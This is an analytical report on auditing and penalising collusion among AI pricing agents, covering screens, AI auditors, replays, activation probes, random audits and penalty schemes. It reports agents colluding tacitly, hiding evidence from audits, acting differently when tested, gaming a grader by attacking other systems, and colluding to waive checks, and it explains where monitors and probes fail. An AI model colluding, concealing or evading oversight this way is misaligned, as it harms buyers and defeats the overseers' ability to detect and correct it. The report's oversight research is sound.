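Suppose the marketplace has 10,000 pairs of competing agents, and 100 of them collude. A screen catches 90% of the colluding pairs and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It flags 90 guilty pairs and 495 innocent ones, so only 15% of its flags are right. Even a decent screen can produce mostly false flags when collusion is rare. If 1,000 of the pairs colluded, two thirds of the same screen's flags would be right.

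A second, equally accurate check helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first check's. Of the 585 flagged pairs, it again flags 81 colluding pairs and about 25 innocent ones, so about 77% of the remaining flags are correct. But the number of colluding pairs missed rises from 10 to 19.

The two checks may well make the same mistakes, however, particularly if both are AI systems built on one model. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, give a formula for this. If each check goes wrong with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the chance that both go wrong is

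p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

They apply it to faults that both auditors miss, but it works equally well for false alarms.

| Correlation between the checks | Guilty pairs flagged twice | Innocent pairs flagged twice | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81 | 25 | 77% |
| 0.2 | 83 | 119 | 41% |
| 0.5 | 86 | 260 | 25% |
| 1 | 90 | 495 | 15% |

Even a modest correlation between checks removes much of the benefit of having several. Adding more doesn't restore it, because n checks with correlation ρ are equivalent to only n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, no number of checks is equivalent to more than two independent ones. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to roughly two independent votes, so using models from different companies doesn't guarantee independence.

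A small experiment in MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) suggests that an auditing tool can have a blind spot when it is built on the same model it audits. Researchers trained some models to habitually bring up Italian food and others to bring up submarines, then built auditing tools on models with these habits. Each tool caught the other habit but missed the one its own model had.

Some mistakes coincide simply because some cases are hard for everyone. Ghanem and Al-Bander recall an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 separately written versions of a program failed together far more often than expected by chance. So it seems wise for the second check to use different evidence as well as a different model. A price screen and a reading of the messages can each be wrong, but there are fewer reasons for both to be wrong about the same pair.

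### Reading the messages behind the flags

AI has to do much of the reading, as it did in the investigation of the OpenAI incident. The evidence included about 1,300 transcripts, some millions of tokens (word fragments) long, and the investigators spent roughly $400,000 on AI to analyse it (Hall and Thompson, 2026, *How reliably can AI audit AI?*).

False alarms are the usual problem. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* describes a study in which GPT-5 caught about 98% of the cases where an agent had gamed its scoring. The article also reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, which would mean that 40% of the flags were correct.

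A clean transcript is weak evidence of innocence because many agents that collude write nothing incriminating. Rose and colleagues examined one set of simulations in which agents had colluded without being told to, and the agents put their coordination into words in only 2 of the 229 collusive runs.

The auditor also has to know how much of the conversation the record covers. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a register of web addresses in which 74 readings had stopped at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the recording software's limit. Each fingerprint was correct, but only for the first part of the page. They recommend that every important record state whether the recording finished and what it left out.

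### Replaying the episode without communication

The auditor can test whether the messages affected the agents' behavior by restoring both agents to an earlier point, giving them the same costs and price history, and letting them continue without messages. Fish and colleagues did something similar when they rewound their pricing runs and replaced an agent's notes.

Language models don't give the same answer every time, so one rerun proves little. If the average price typically varies by about $1 from run to run, 20 reruns with messages and 20 without would clearly show a $2 difference.

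If the price drops towards $14.70 without messages, the messages were keeping it high. If it stays at $19.20, the auditor can hide the rival's prices as well. In the experiments by Keppo and colleagues, hiding the prices from just one agent lowered the average price considerably, which suggests that the agents had been responding to each other. If the price stays high even with the rival's prices hidden, that points to something other than collusion, such as agents that are bad at pricing.

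Replays have practical problems. Removing every message also removes honest ones, such as those about a shared van, so it is better to replace only the suspicious messages with neutral text. The owners have to hand over their agents' instructions and notes, and the model's provider may have retired the version they used. An agent may also recognise the replay as a test and behave better than it did in the market. No one has yet tested how well replays would work as evidence against real firms.

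### Looking inside the models

Agents' messages may show no sign of collusion even when they are colluding, but the models' internal activity may reveal it. As a model processes and generates text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that learns which patterns in these numbers accompany a behaviour such as lying. Rose and colleagues at Oxford trained probes on simulated committees in which some agents secretly colluded. They used the probes to score each agent, then combined the scores, for example by checking whether a few agents were outliers.

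They then tried the probes on blackjack. One agent counted cards and used ordinary table talk to let a teammate know when to raise its bets, with a code that the two had invented before the game. The researchers measured success by AUROC, which is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen colluding game a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. A coin toss gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. On each of four families of open models, the best method reached 0.99 or more. By comparison, when the team asked Claude Sonnet 5 to look for suspicious behaviour in the table talk, it flagged every game, according to Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?*

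The researchers had told those agents to collude. The probes worked only partly on simulations where collusion arose by itself, as it did between the charger shops. Mohsin and Rahman (2026) offer a likely explanation in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* They ran 2,500 committee discussions between copies of Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model. They gave some agents a secret instruction to steer the vote, and gave others the same instruction plus a note saying the agent had decided to refuse.

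A probe built with Oxford's method could not distinguish agents that colluded from agents that refused (AUROC 0.46). Mohsin and Rahman trained a better probe by including refusals in its examples, and it separated the two groups perfectly. But its AUROC fell to 0.61 when they removed the instruction to collude from the text the model was reading. The probe had mostly been detecting that instruction, which an auditor with access to the agent's instructions could find without a probe.

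A probe can still detect some collusion without the instruction. Mohsin and Rahman trained another probe on agents that had all received the same prompt and chosen freely whether to join in, and it scored 0.73. Before the vote, it caught 45% of collusion attempts while wrongly flagging 1% of other discussions. On a marketplace with 100 colluding pairs among 10,000, that would mean 45 true flags and 99 false ones, so about 31% of flags would be right. That is better than the screen on prices, but it would miss more than half of the cartels. Probes scored 0.995 at identifying agents whose collusive goal the researchers had trained into the model itself.

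The other limit is that probes need access to a model's activations. Developers can see the activations of their own models, and anyone who runs an open model can see that model's. A shop that rents a closed model over the internet cannot, and neither can the market operator. The operator would have to persuade the developer to probe agents run by the developer's customers, or admit only agents that run on open models.

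### From a high price to proof

The person deciding how to respond may have a suspicious price pattern, an ambiguous message and a replay that supports the suspicion. Whether this evidence is enough depends on the action they are considering. A 15% chance of guilt is high enough to justify reading the messages but far too low to justify punishing anyone. Even at 77%, nearly one accusation in four would be wrong.

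American law also requires proof of an agreement. SCOCAblog's *The limits of competition regulation in an AI-driven market* explains that courts can infer one from circumstantial evidence, such as exchanges of sensitive information, but parallel conduct alone is not enough. In *Old Crime, New Code*, a speech from May 2026, Glad applies this to hub-and-spoke cases, where prosecutors must prove a "rim", meaning an agreement among the firms themselves. In two cases about hotel pricing software, courts dismissed the claims mainly because the plaintiffs had not alleged a rim. A Seattle court let a similar claim against the software company Yardi go ahead.

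Sellers can easily reach a cartel's price without a rim, meaning an agreement among themselves. Schwartz (2026) points to simple programs that copy competitors' prices, which millions of online sellers can turn on with a few clicks. Suppose charger shop B does this. Shop A soon learns that B will match any price it sets, so it can't win customers by cutting. Its best choice is then $19.20, the price a single owner of both shops would charge. Both shops end up at that price even though A considered only its own profit and B did nothing more than turn on the program.

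Matching behaviour can also come from similar training. If a model given the same cost data picks $15.99 in 80% of runs, two shops that rent it will charge the same price at least 64% of the time, even if neither looks at the other's prices. An auditor whose baseline comes from shops with different models would find this very suspicious. An auditor can distinguish similarity from coordination by changing one shop's price in a replay and watching the other shop. Agents that are merely alike won't react. Competing agents may react too, so the auditor has to examine how they react. A competitor moves to its new best price, whereas a cartel member tends to cut its price sharply, then raise it again once the rival has returned to the high price.

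Even firm evidence of harm may not show which agent caused it. If the auditor replaces either A or B with a program that prices competitively, the price falls towards $14.70. Each agent therefore seems responsible for the whole $4.50, and the replay can't show which of them proposed the high price. The messages might, if the names on them are right. During the OpenAI incident, an agent accidentally posted under another's name, and nineteen agents responded by publishing keys and signing their messages, according to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026). But METR found that one agent acted on a signature it had never checked.

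Glad is more optimistic about evidence, because every automated bid and every query to a pricing model leaves a record. A pricing system also has more potential whistleblowers than a cartel of executives, including the engineers who built it and the staff who sold it. In January 2026 the department paid its first whistleblower reward, $1 million, for information about bid-rigging in online car auctions. Witness testimony also hardly depends on the auditor's software.

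### Random audits and agents that hide

An auditor who only follows up flags will miss whatever the screens don't cover, so some audits should be random. Gary Becker's standard economic argument (1968) is that misconduct isn't worthwhile if the expected penalty exceeds the gain, so a large enough penalty can make up for rare inspections. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) adds agents that can hide what they did. In its model, more auditing deters some violations but leads agents to hide the rest better.

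An example with invented penalties shows how both can happen at once. One shop would gain $60 a round from collusion and another would gain $117. A shop exposed by an audit pays $5,000. An agent can disguise its messages for $30 a round, which halves the chance that an audit finds anything.

| Rounds audited | Shop that gains $60 | Shop that gains $117 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Colludes without hiding | Colludes without hiding |
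| 2% | Competes | Colludes and hides |

At an audit rate of 1%, the expected penalty is $50 a round, so collusion is profitable for both shops. Hiding it would save only $25, less than the $30 it costs. At 2%, the expected penalty doubles to $100 and the first shop stops colluding. The second now saves $50 by spending $30 to hide, and still makes $37 a round from colluding. Audits expose it in 1% of rounds, the same as before. An operator who saw fewer violations in the audits might conclude that the problem was nearly solved.

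*AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase* (Nordqvist, 2026) sets out conditions under which rare audits can still deter every type of agent in the model. The evidence must survive attempts to conceal it, the agent must not know beforehand which actions the auditor will check, and the penalties must be strong enough. To meet the first condition, an operator needs a log that the agents can't alter. It can meet the second by choosing which rounds to audit only after they are over. If agents can easily erase all the evidence, no penalty is large enough, and Gans and Holden would instead reduce the gains from a violation, make concealment harder, or give agents credit for stopping. A marketplace could reward an agent that reports a price-fixing proposal.

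The theory fits the OpenAI incident rather well. OpenAI's grader did not check how the agents had obtained their answers. Gans and Holden note that many of the agents already had the answers they needed, but expected such a check and kept attacking other systems to find ways around it.

The model fits a marketplace less well in one respect, because it assumes that the company providing the agent writes the agent's objective and can make the penalty in it as large as necessary. A market operator can only penalise the agent's owner, who has limited money and can leave the market. The result is also a prediction about agents that understand their incentives, and nobody has yet measured how real agents respond.

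### Triggered audits and overloaded reviewers

Overseers can also audit only when something looks suspicious. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) tests a cheap filter that decides when to call an expensive AI auditor. In two simulated multi-agent systems, with ten attacks and ten harmless runs each, the filtered version caught every attack and raised no false alarms, as did an auditor that checked everything. Across the experiments, the filtered version made 347 requests to the AI auditor instead of 1,215. The model provider's safety filter blocked 15 of the 347 requests. This is a weakness in an auditor because the most alarming messages are probably the most likely to trigger the safety filter.

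Cheaper detection also makes human review of the flags the bottleneck. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models a regulator and a firm that can respond to a penalty by redesigning its harmful conduct, which the regulator must then detect again. Until the regulator invests enough in monitoring, improvements may add to its work without reducing the harm, because the firm keeps redesigning. If the firm uses AI to redesign more cheaply, the regulator has to invest even more before the firm stops.

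Jin and colleagues find that the false alarm rate matters as much as the detection rate when human reviewers are scarce, and in the example with 10,000 pairs it matters more. If reviewers can examine 100 flagged pairs a month, about 15 of the pairs they examine with the original screen will have colluded. A screen that caught every colluding pair would raise this only to 17, but halving the false alarm rate to 2.5% would raise it to 27. An operator with a long review queue should therefore reduce false alarms before trying to catch more of the colluding pairs.

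### Choosing the auditor

Every candidate for the job has some reason to look away, or some weakness that would stop it from seeing.

| Auditor | Main advantage | Main conflict or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Market operator | Already has the prices and messages | Earns fees from the sellers it audits, and may sell its own goods |
| Outside firm | Has experience from other markets | Wants the client to hire it again |
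| Public authority | Can demand evidence and has no sales to protect | Has few staff and may face political pressure |
| Another AI system | Can read everything quickly | May share the agents' blind spots, or collude with them |

Ghanem and Al-Bander propose to grade an audit's independence from 0 to 3 on each of three questions: who controls the auditor, how many technical components it shares with the system it audits, and who could have altered the evidence. The lowest grade counts for the whole audit, so even a distinguished outside firm would get a low grade if it checked agents with the agents' own model. They also calculate that a conventional internal audit, with a human team, a second agent from the same model family, and the provider's logs, might surface 5.9% of the faults it could in principle see. This figure is a warning rather than a measurement, because it rests on values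 they assumed, including that the second agent shares 90% of the first one's blind spots.

Outside auditors need access that does not expose the firm's secrets. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an attempt at this by AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing. AVERI tested Google's Gemini on questions that Google could not see, while the model's internals stayed hidden from AVERI. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. The test still required some trust in Google, and nobody published a safety score. A marketplace could use a similar arrangement to let an auditor run secret screens on a shop's agent without seeing its pricing strategy.

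A public authority can also continue monitoring after a case ends. The proposed RealPage settlement would run for seven years and include a court-appointed monitor, according to EDRM's *DOJ Antitrust Division's Reported AI Use Raises the eDiscovery Bar* (2026). EDRM adds that the Justice Department reportedly uses AI in its own investigations, so its reviewers will also have to ask which model read the documents.

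It would be sensible for the operator to run the first screens, because it has the data, and for an outside auditor to read the messages and run the replays, using a different model from the one the agents use. The operator would pay into a fund for the outside audit, but a public authority or a body that includes consumers would choose the auditor, so that the auditor would have less reason to find nothing in order to keep its contract.

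## Penalising collusion while a market is running

An audit that ends with a person weighing the evidence may take weeks, and the two charger shops can keep charging $19.20 in the meantime. A market operator can act sooner by automatically penalising suspicious behaviour. The penalties must be large enough to deter collusion, and the operator needs a way to reverse them because they rest on weaker evidence than a full audit provides.

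### How large a penalty has to be

Write Δπ for the extra profit a seller makes by colluding, p for the chance that colluding leads to a penalty, and S for the size of the penalty. By Gary Becker's argument about expected penalties, collusion stops paying when

pS ≥ Δπ

In the lamp market, each seller gains $50 a round by fixing output. If the operator penalises 10% of colluding sellers each round, the penalty must be at least $500.

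The three quantities have to cover the same period. Over ten rounds the gain is $500, so if 10% is the chance of a single penalty in all ten rounds, S must be $5,000. A $500 fine would cost the seller only $50 on average. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, who use this condition to design penalties for AI agents, define the gain per round but the chance of a penalty over a "monitoring window", which may last longer, so it is easy to mismatch the periods.

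The condition also ignores mistakes. If the operator wrongly penalises an honest seller with probability f, competing costs fS on average, and the condition becomes

(p − f)S ≥ Δπ

If the operator penalises 10% of colluding sellers and 5% of honest ones over ten rounds, the penalty has to be $10,000 instead of $5,000. If it penalises both equally often, no penalty deters collusion.

### Governance graphs

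A governance graph is a published, machine-readable list of the states an agent can be in and the rules for moving between them. The version that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues built has five states:

| State | Consequence | What comes next |
|---|---|---|
| Active | None | A warning, if the software detects a suspicious pattern |
| Warning | A notice, at no cost | Active again after a set time, or a fine if the pattern continues |
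| Fined | 35% of the round's profit, rising to 75% and then 100%, with a $200 minimum | Active or credited after clean rounds, or suspension |
| Credited | A short period of rehabilitation | Active again, or back under review |
| Suspended | No sales for a fixed time, such as five rounds | Active again when the time is up |

A firm earns a credit for two clean rounds and can use it to lower its fine by one level. It can hold up to three credits.

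Two programs run the graph. A detector compares quantities and market shares with fixed thresholds each round, without a language model. A controller then moves the firm to another state, but only if the published graph contains that move. An append-only log records the evidence, the rule and a fingerprint of the version of the rules in force, so a firm can check afterwards whether the operator followed them. Each round, every firm gets a notice with its own status, its rivals' status and advice on how to recover.

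A cartel can read the published thresholds. One threshold uses the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares, which is 0.5 for two equal sellers and 1 for a single seller. A firm doesn't count as recovered while the index is above 0.65. Two colluding sellers can work out that splitting each product 77 to 23 keeps the index just below that limit.

### The experiment

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested the graph in a market from Lin, Ojha and colleagues' *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024). Two firms can each make products A and B. Each product's price is 100 − Q/2 dollars, where Q is the total number of units of it that the firms offer. In the main version, firm 1 makes A for $40 and B for $50, and firm 2's costs are reversed. The agents choose quantities each round to maximise long-run profit. They see recent results and keep notes, but can't send messages.

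In a 50-round run by Lin and colleagues with two GPT-4.1 agents, each firm ended up making only the product that cost it less to make, and the buyers' surplus was about 27% lower than under competition. Neither firm returned to the product it had given up, although doing so would have been profitable in the short run. GPT-4.1 agents also divided the market when the costs were $49 and $50, so a cost advantage alone can't explain the division.

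Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran this market under three conditions: without rules, with a written prohibition on collusion in the agents' instructions, and with the governance graph. They used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, pairing each model with itself and with each of the others. Each of the six pairings ran 15 times per condition, for a total of 90 runs per condition. The researchers chose the fines and thresholds in preliminary runs and fixed them before the reported runs.

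Each run received a score from 0 to 4 based on how much more each firm specialised, and how much more one firm dominated each product, than under competition.

| | No rules | Written prohibition | Enforced penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe collusion (level 4) | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Strong or severe (level 3 or 4) | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average level | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

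Penalties lowered the average level of collusion in all six pairings. If penalties had no effect, all six would move in the same direction by chance about 3% of the time. The prohibition hardly helped, and two GPT-5 Mini agents scored worse with it (3.60) than without it (2.93).

Other experiments suggest that the effect of a written prohibition is hard to predict. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) describes tests in the charger market with a small DeepSeek model. When the researchers told the agents to avoid collusion, the average price rose from $16.69 to $19.00 and the firms earned less. GPT-5.4 responded better to such instructions, and Keppo and colleagues' GPT-5-mini agents cut their prices almost to cost.

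### Did buyers benefit?

The fall from 50% to 5.6% is large, but it may be weak evidence about what buyers paid. The detector penalised firms for specialising and for dominating a product, and the score measured the same two things. The notices even included the instruction "Diversify across commodities". The agents complied, but Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues don't report the buyers' surplus.

Specialisation isn't always bad for buyers. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues mention that Lin's agents often settled on making about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. The table shows that outcome and three others under the demand and costs of Lin's market, with the score each would get.

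| Each firm's output (cheaper product, dearer product) | Price | Profit of each firm | Buyers' surplus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing: 47 and 27 | $63.33 | $1,444 | $2,689 | 0 |
| Complete division: 60 and 0 | $70.00 | $1,800 | $1,800 | 4 |
| Lopsided: 80 and 5 | $57.50 | $1,438 | $3,613 | 4 |
| Both products cut by 18%: 38 and 22 | $70.00 | $1,582 | $1,800 | 0 |

The 80-and-5 outcome counts as severe collusion, yet buyers pay less than under competition and the firms earn slightly less. Each firm concentrates on what it makes cheaply. In the last row, the firms restrict output as a cartel would, and buyers lose $889 a round. The score is still 0 because it depends only on proportions, which haven't changed. The detector might still flag this case, since it also tests for firms that change output together or keep their outputs very similar.

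So some of the "severe" runs may have been harmless, and some of the improvement may not have helped buyers. A better test would compare prices and buyers' surplus across the three conditions and score the outcome with measures the detector doesn't use.

The penalties also corrected collusion more than they prevented it. The software took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. On average, the first penalty took effect around the fifth round. It is unclear how much the fines contributed, because the firms also received advice every round. A test that sent the notices without the fines would show this.

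Finally, the market was very simple. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) points out that studies of this kind often have only two agents and fixed rules of interaction. With more sellers, the detector would have to identify which were colluding. Agents that can send messages could also agree on how to stay just inside the thresholds.

### Fines that grow with the overcharge

The size of the fines probably explains much of the effect. In Lin's market, firms that divide the market completely each earn an extra $356 a round. A 35% fine on a profit of $1,800 is $630, so a firm fined in 57% of rounds would be better off competing. At the 100% rate, a fine in one round out of five is enough to make competing more profitable.

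*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* reports a much weaker result with much smaller fines. A language model acting as a warden fined the charger shops, generally by a few percent of their profit. The average price fell only from $16.69 to $16.41. Without fines, each shop earned about $274 a round, $51 more than under competition. Even a 3% fine in every round would have cost each shop just $8 a round.

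Another weakness of a fixed fine is that a cartel willing to risk it at $16 has no reason to stop there, since the fine is the same at $19.20. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, therefore tested a penalty based on the work of economist Joseph Harrington. The software keeps a running total of each shop's overcharges. Each round, it multiplies this total by a chance of detection that rises with the average price, and deducts the result from the shop's profit. The shops don't know the formula and see only the reduced profit.

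Garra used the charger market with DeepSeek-V3.1 and the instructions that had led to the highest prices in Fish and colleagues' experiments. Without intervention, the average price was $17.30. A warning that the market was monitored reduced it to $15.82, and the growing penalty reduced it to $15.08, close to the competitive price of $14.73. Each condition had only seven runs, so these figures are rough.

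An operator that doesn't know the competitive price could instead penalise prices above the market average. *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Price Collusion in Two-sided Markets* (2024) tested this on learning algorithms, and a large enough penalty nearly eliminated collusion. The right size of penalty depended on the market. The rule discourages a shop from being the first to raise its price, but if both shops already charge $19.20, neither is above the average, so neither is penalised.

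### Leniency for the first to report

Fines work better if members of a cartel have a reason to expose it. Under a leniency programme, the first member to confess and provide evidence escapes punishment. The truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion this way when it revealed a European cartel. Members that confess later usually get smaller reductions in their fines.

Suppose the fine in the lamp market is $2,000 and audits catch 10% of cartels within ten rounds. Colluding still pays, because each seller gains $500 and loses $200 on average. Now the operator offers immunity to the first seller that reports, and a report ends the cartel at once. A seller that stays silent makes $300 on average if its rival does the same, but pays $2,000 if the rival reports. If r is the chance that the rival reports, reporting is the better choice when

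300 × (1 − r) < 2,000 × r

which means that r is above 13%. A fairly small chance of betrayal is enough to break up a cartel that audits alone would not deter.

Agents may not behave like this. Two copies of the same model, given the same information, will tend to make the same decision, so r could be close to zero. None of the agents in the OpenAI incident reported the others, although nobody had offered them immunity. Tacit collusion is even harder to address with leniency. Idowu and colleagues expect leniency to work well against it because no agent could rely on its partner, but they also warn that an agent may collude without any internal representation of collusion. The warning seems more convincing, since the charger agents have made no agreement and have little to confess beyond prices the operator can already see.

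### Protecting the shop that cuts its price

An operator can reward a shop for leaving a cartel without asking for a confession. Under the "two stage price drop rule" of Banerjee (2023), in *Combating Algorithmic Collusion*, the marketplace promises to protect a shop that cuts its price if its rivals then cut theirs. In the version for pricing software, it works like this:

1. Both charger shops charge $19.20. Shop A cuts its price to $16.50 and earns $410 that round.
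2. Shop B responds by charging $14.70.
3. Shop A keeps its price at $16.50. It now sells only 30 chargers and earns $197.
4. The marketplace pays shop A the missing $213, and does so every round until the price war ends.

Shop B can no longer punish shop A, so the threat that held the price at $19.20 disappears. In theory, each shop then hurries to cut its price first, both drop straight to the competitive price, and the marketplace never has to pay.

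Banerjee tested the rule with Q-learning programs. The rule cut the average price from $16.89 to $15.86, removing about 47% of the markup over the competitive price, and the marketplace paid nothing in any run. The marketplace has to estimate the shops' costs, but the rule still removed about a quarter of the markup when the estimate was 10% too low or 25% too high.

Real shops could exploit the promise by staging two small price cuts and sharing the payment. Banerjee replies that no court would enforce such a deal, so the shop that received the money would keep it. But two shops that secretly share an owner don't need a court, and agents that meet every day could take turns receiving the payment. The rule may also go wrong when wholesale prices fall. If shop A passes on the saving first and shop B follows, the marketplace owes shop A money although nobody has colluded or punished anyone.

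Banerjee's rewritten version from May 2026, *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms*, replaces the payments with orders. The operator collects buyers' commitments to purchase at a lower price and gives the whole block to the seller that undercuts by enough. For a limited time, rivals can't win those buyers back. With deep-learning programs as sellers, the average price in the charger market fell from $16.46 to $15.65. The marketplace pays no subsidy in this version, but it needs buyers willing to commit in advance, such as businesses that reorder regularly.

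### Bounties and false reports

Outsiders may notice a cartel as well. Idowu and colleagues suggest a bounty pool that pays any agent whose report the operator confirms. These agents could include both ordinary traders and observers that don't trade.

Without a bounty, many agents may leave reporting to others, because everyone benefits from a report but only the reporter bears the burden of making it. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) cites a similar problem in experiments where agents could contribute to a common pot and pay to punish those who didn't. Older language models kept contributions at 69–94%. Reasoning models kept them at only 27–63%, and their explicit reasoning led them to let others pay.

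The profit from getting a rival suspended may be a stronger temptation to lie than the bounty. If one of the two lamp sellers gets the other suspended for five rounds, it can sell 30 lamps at $70 and earn $900 a round instead of $400. The extra profit comes to $2,500, five times the $500 bounty. If 5% of false reports get past the operator's checks, a false report earns an average of $150, which is 5% of the combined $3,000.

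The operator can remove this profit by requiring a deposit of about $160 with each report and keeping it if the report proves unfounded. An honest agent with a 50% chance of proving its case would still gain $170 on average. Idowu and colleagues fear that the cost of examining false reports could overwhelm the system, and the deposits would also help pay for these checks.

Agents could also collude in order to collect the reward. Over ten rounds, the two lamp sellers earn an extra $1,000 between them. One then reports the other, escapes punishment and shares the bounty. The plan is profitable if

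1,000 + bounty > fine

With a $2,000 fine, the bounty therefore has to stay below $1,000. But if the fined seller can disappear without paying, any bounty is too high. The operator should pay bounties only out of fines it has collected, and make the reporter give back what it earned from the cartel.

### Appeals and wrongful suspensions

Suspension is a poor penalty in a market with few sellers. If the operator suspends one of the two lamp sellers, the other raises its price from $60 to $70, the price a cartel would charge. Over five rounds, the buyers lose $1,750 and the suspended firm loses $2,000 in profit it would have earned honestly.

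The operator could suspend the agent and let the firm keep selling at prices set by a person. Idowu and colleagues also list milder restrictions, such as cutting off an agent's messages, shared memory or tools. The governance graph in the experiment used suspension sparingly, and the software refused 244 requests for it because the suspicious behaviour hadn't lasted long enough.

Fines are easier to reverse than suspensions. The operator can hold the money in a separate account and return it with interest if an appeal succeeds. It can't give back sales lost during a suspension, so it should have to compensate a firm it wrongly suspends. Anyone who deliberately filed a false report should pay first. The operator should cover the rest from its own money, so that it has a reason to check the evidence before it suspends anyone.

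The owner of a penalised agent needs a right of appeal. So do excluded parties, such as a consumer organisation that disagrees with the operator's decision to close a case without a penalty. Törnberg warns that appeals can repeat the original bias unless they are independent, so someone outside the marketplace should decide them without relying on the same detector.

An appeal has to examine more than whether the software followed its rules. If it examined only that, the firms that made 80 and 5 units would lose, because the graph prohibits specialisation. They should be able to show that buyers paid less. Appeals should also be able to correct uneven treatment. In the experiment, one firm's notice showed $3,028 in penalties paid and a rate of 100%, while its only rival was listed as "Clear", even though it takes two firms to divide a market.

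Good appeals can strengthen deterrence. In the earlier example, the operator penalised 10% of colluding sellers and 5% of honest ones, so deterring collusion required a $10,000 penalty. If appeals reduce the share of honest sellers penalised to 1% without overturning any penalties on colluding sellers, a penalty of about $5,600 is enough.

### Reaching the principal, and the agent's notes

In the experiments, a fine only reduces the profit figure that the agent sees. On a real marketplace, an owner can replace a fined agent, so the owner should owe the fine and the new agent should inherit the old one's status.

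An owner can also abandon the whole business. The operator can then collect only what it already holds, so it may want a deposit. If it catches 10% of colluding sellers in ten rounds, the lamp sellers would each have to deposit $5,000, which is more than 12 rounds of honest profit. A deposit that large would keep out small newcomers, who help keep prices down. The operator could instead hold back part of each seller's revenue for a few weeks, which would be easier on newcomers because the amount grows with their sales.

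Making the owner pay doesn't necessarily change what the agent does next. In an experiment described in *Sticky Collusion* (2026), agents that were supposed to check each other's work learned to waive a rule together, and they continued after the researchers removed the incentive. Replacing one agent ended the pair's collusion, but the remaining agent kept behaving as before. The habit persisted through the agents' memory, and keeping only part of that memory was often enough to sustain it.

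A charger agent that returns from suspension with its old notes may therefore go straight back to $19.20, and a new agent that receives those notes may do the same. Before either agent trades, the operator should save a sealed copy of the notes as evidence and require the owner to clear them.

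## Who can enforce these rules, and where they fail

Even a good rule does little unless somebody can make the agents' owners follow it, and whether anybody can depends largely on where the agents meet. A market operator can fine the two charger shops because they want to keep selling on its marketplace, but it has no such leverage over a shop that sells only through its own website.

### Enforcement in the three settings

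The three settings described by Reid and colleagues differ in who can enforce rules and in what it costs to break them.

| Setting | Who can compel a firm or its staff | What breaking a rule costs |
|---|---|---|
| One firm | Managers | The agent loses its access, and the person who set it up may lose their job |
| Shared marketplace | The market operator | Fines, withheld revenue, exclusion from that marketplace |
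| Open web | Courts and regulators, if they can find the owner | Often only a lost deal |

The ways of staying outside depend more on the design.

| Design | Inside one firm | On a marketplace | On the open web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Staff run an agent that nobody registered | The owner registers through a front company | The agent gives no name |
| Records | Agents leave notes in a file that nobody logs | The owners agree on prices by phone | The owner keeps no log |
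| Authority | The agent uses an employee's login | The owner signs a mandate that hides the real deal | The agent finds sellers who don't ask for a mandate |
| Market rules | Few apply, because the firm sets all its own prices | Agents signal through prices, or the shop sells elsewhere | No operator exists to write them |
| Audits | Reviewers approve deals without reading them | The owner withholds the agent's instructions | The owner ignores the request |
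| Penalties | Managers overlook conduct that makes money | The owner abandons the business and starts another | The owner disappears |

Managers have the most control but may have little reason to protect outsiders. A firm will readily stop its agents from cheating it, but if two of its agents underpay customers' refunds and the firm keeps the money, customers or a regulator will have to press it to stop them.

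On the open web, a firm can still refuse to deal with any agent that lacks a certificate or a mandate. If enough firms do this, it works much like a rule. But it protects only the parties to each deal. It won't stop two shops that want to fix prices, because neither has a reason to refuse to deal with the other.

Most of the entries in the marketplace column describe a dishonest owner rather than a faulty agent, so better agents wouldn't help much. Reid and colleagues' framework also helps less with these entries, because they leave out cases where a person breaks the agreed rules.

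### Refusing entry

A marketplace operator can refuse entry to a shop, or stop serving it, without going to court. The operator doesn't have to prove an agreement or collect a debt, and can act even if the shop's owner lives in another country.

How much a shop fears this depends on where else it can sell. A competing charger shop earns $223 a round, and colluding adds about $117. Suppose the operator catches a colluding shop in 1% of rounds and shuts it out for 100 rounds each time. If the shop can earn a share b of its usual profit elsewhere in the meantime, colluding costs it on average

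0.01 × 100 × 223 × (1 − b) = 223 × (1 − b)

dollars a round. This is more than the $117 gain only if b is below about 48%. A shop that can move half its business to another marketplace has little to fear.

Sellers benefit from moving to a marketplace with looser rules only if shoppers move too. If chargers cost $19.20 there and $14.70 on the strict marketplace, shoppers' agents can find the difference in seconds. Sellers leaving is a bigger problem when most of them leave together, shoppers rarely compare marketplaces, or the strict marketplace has to raise its fees to pay for auditors.

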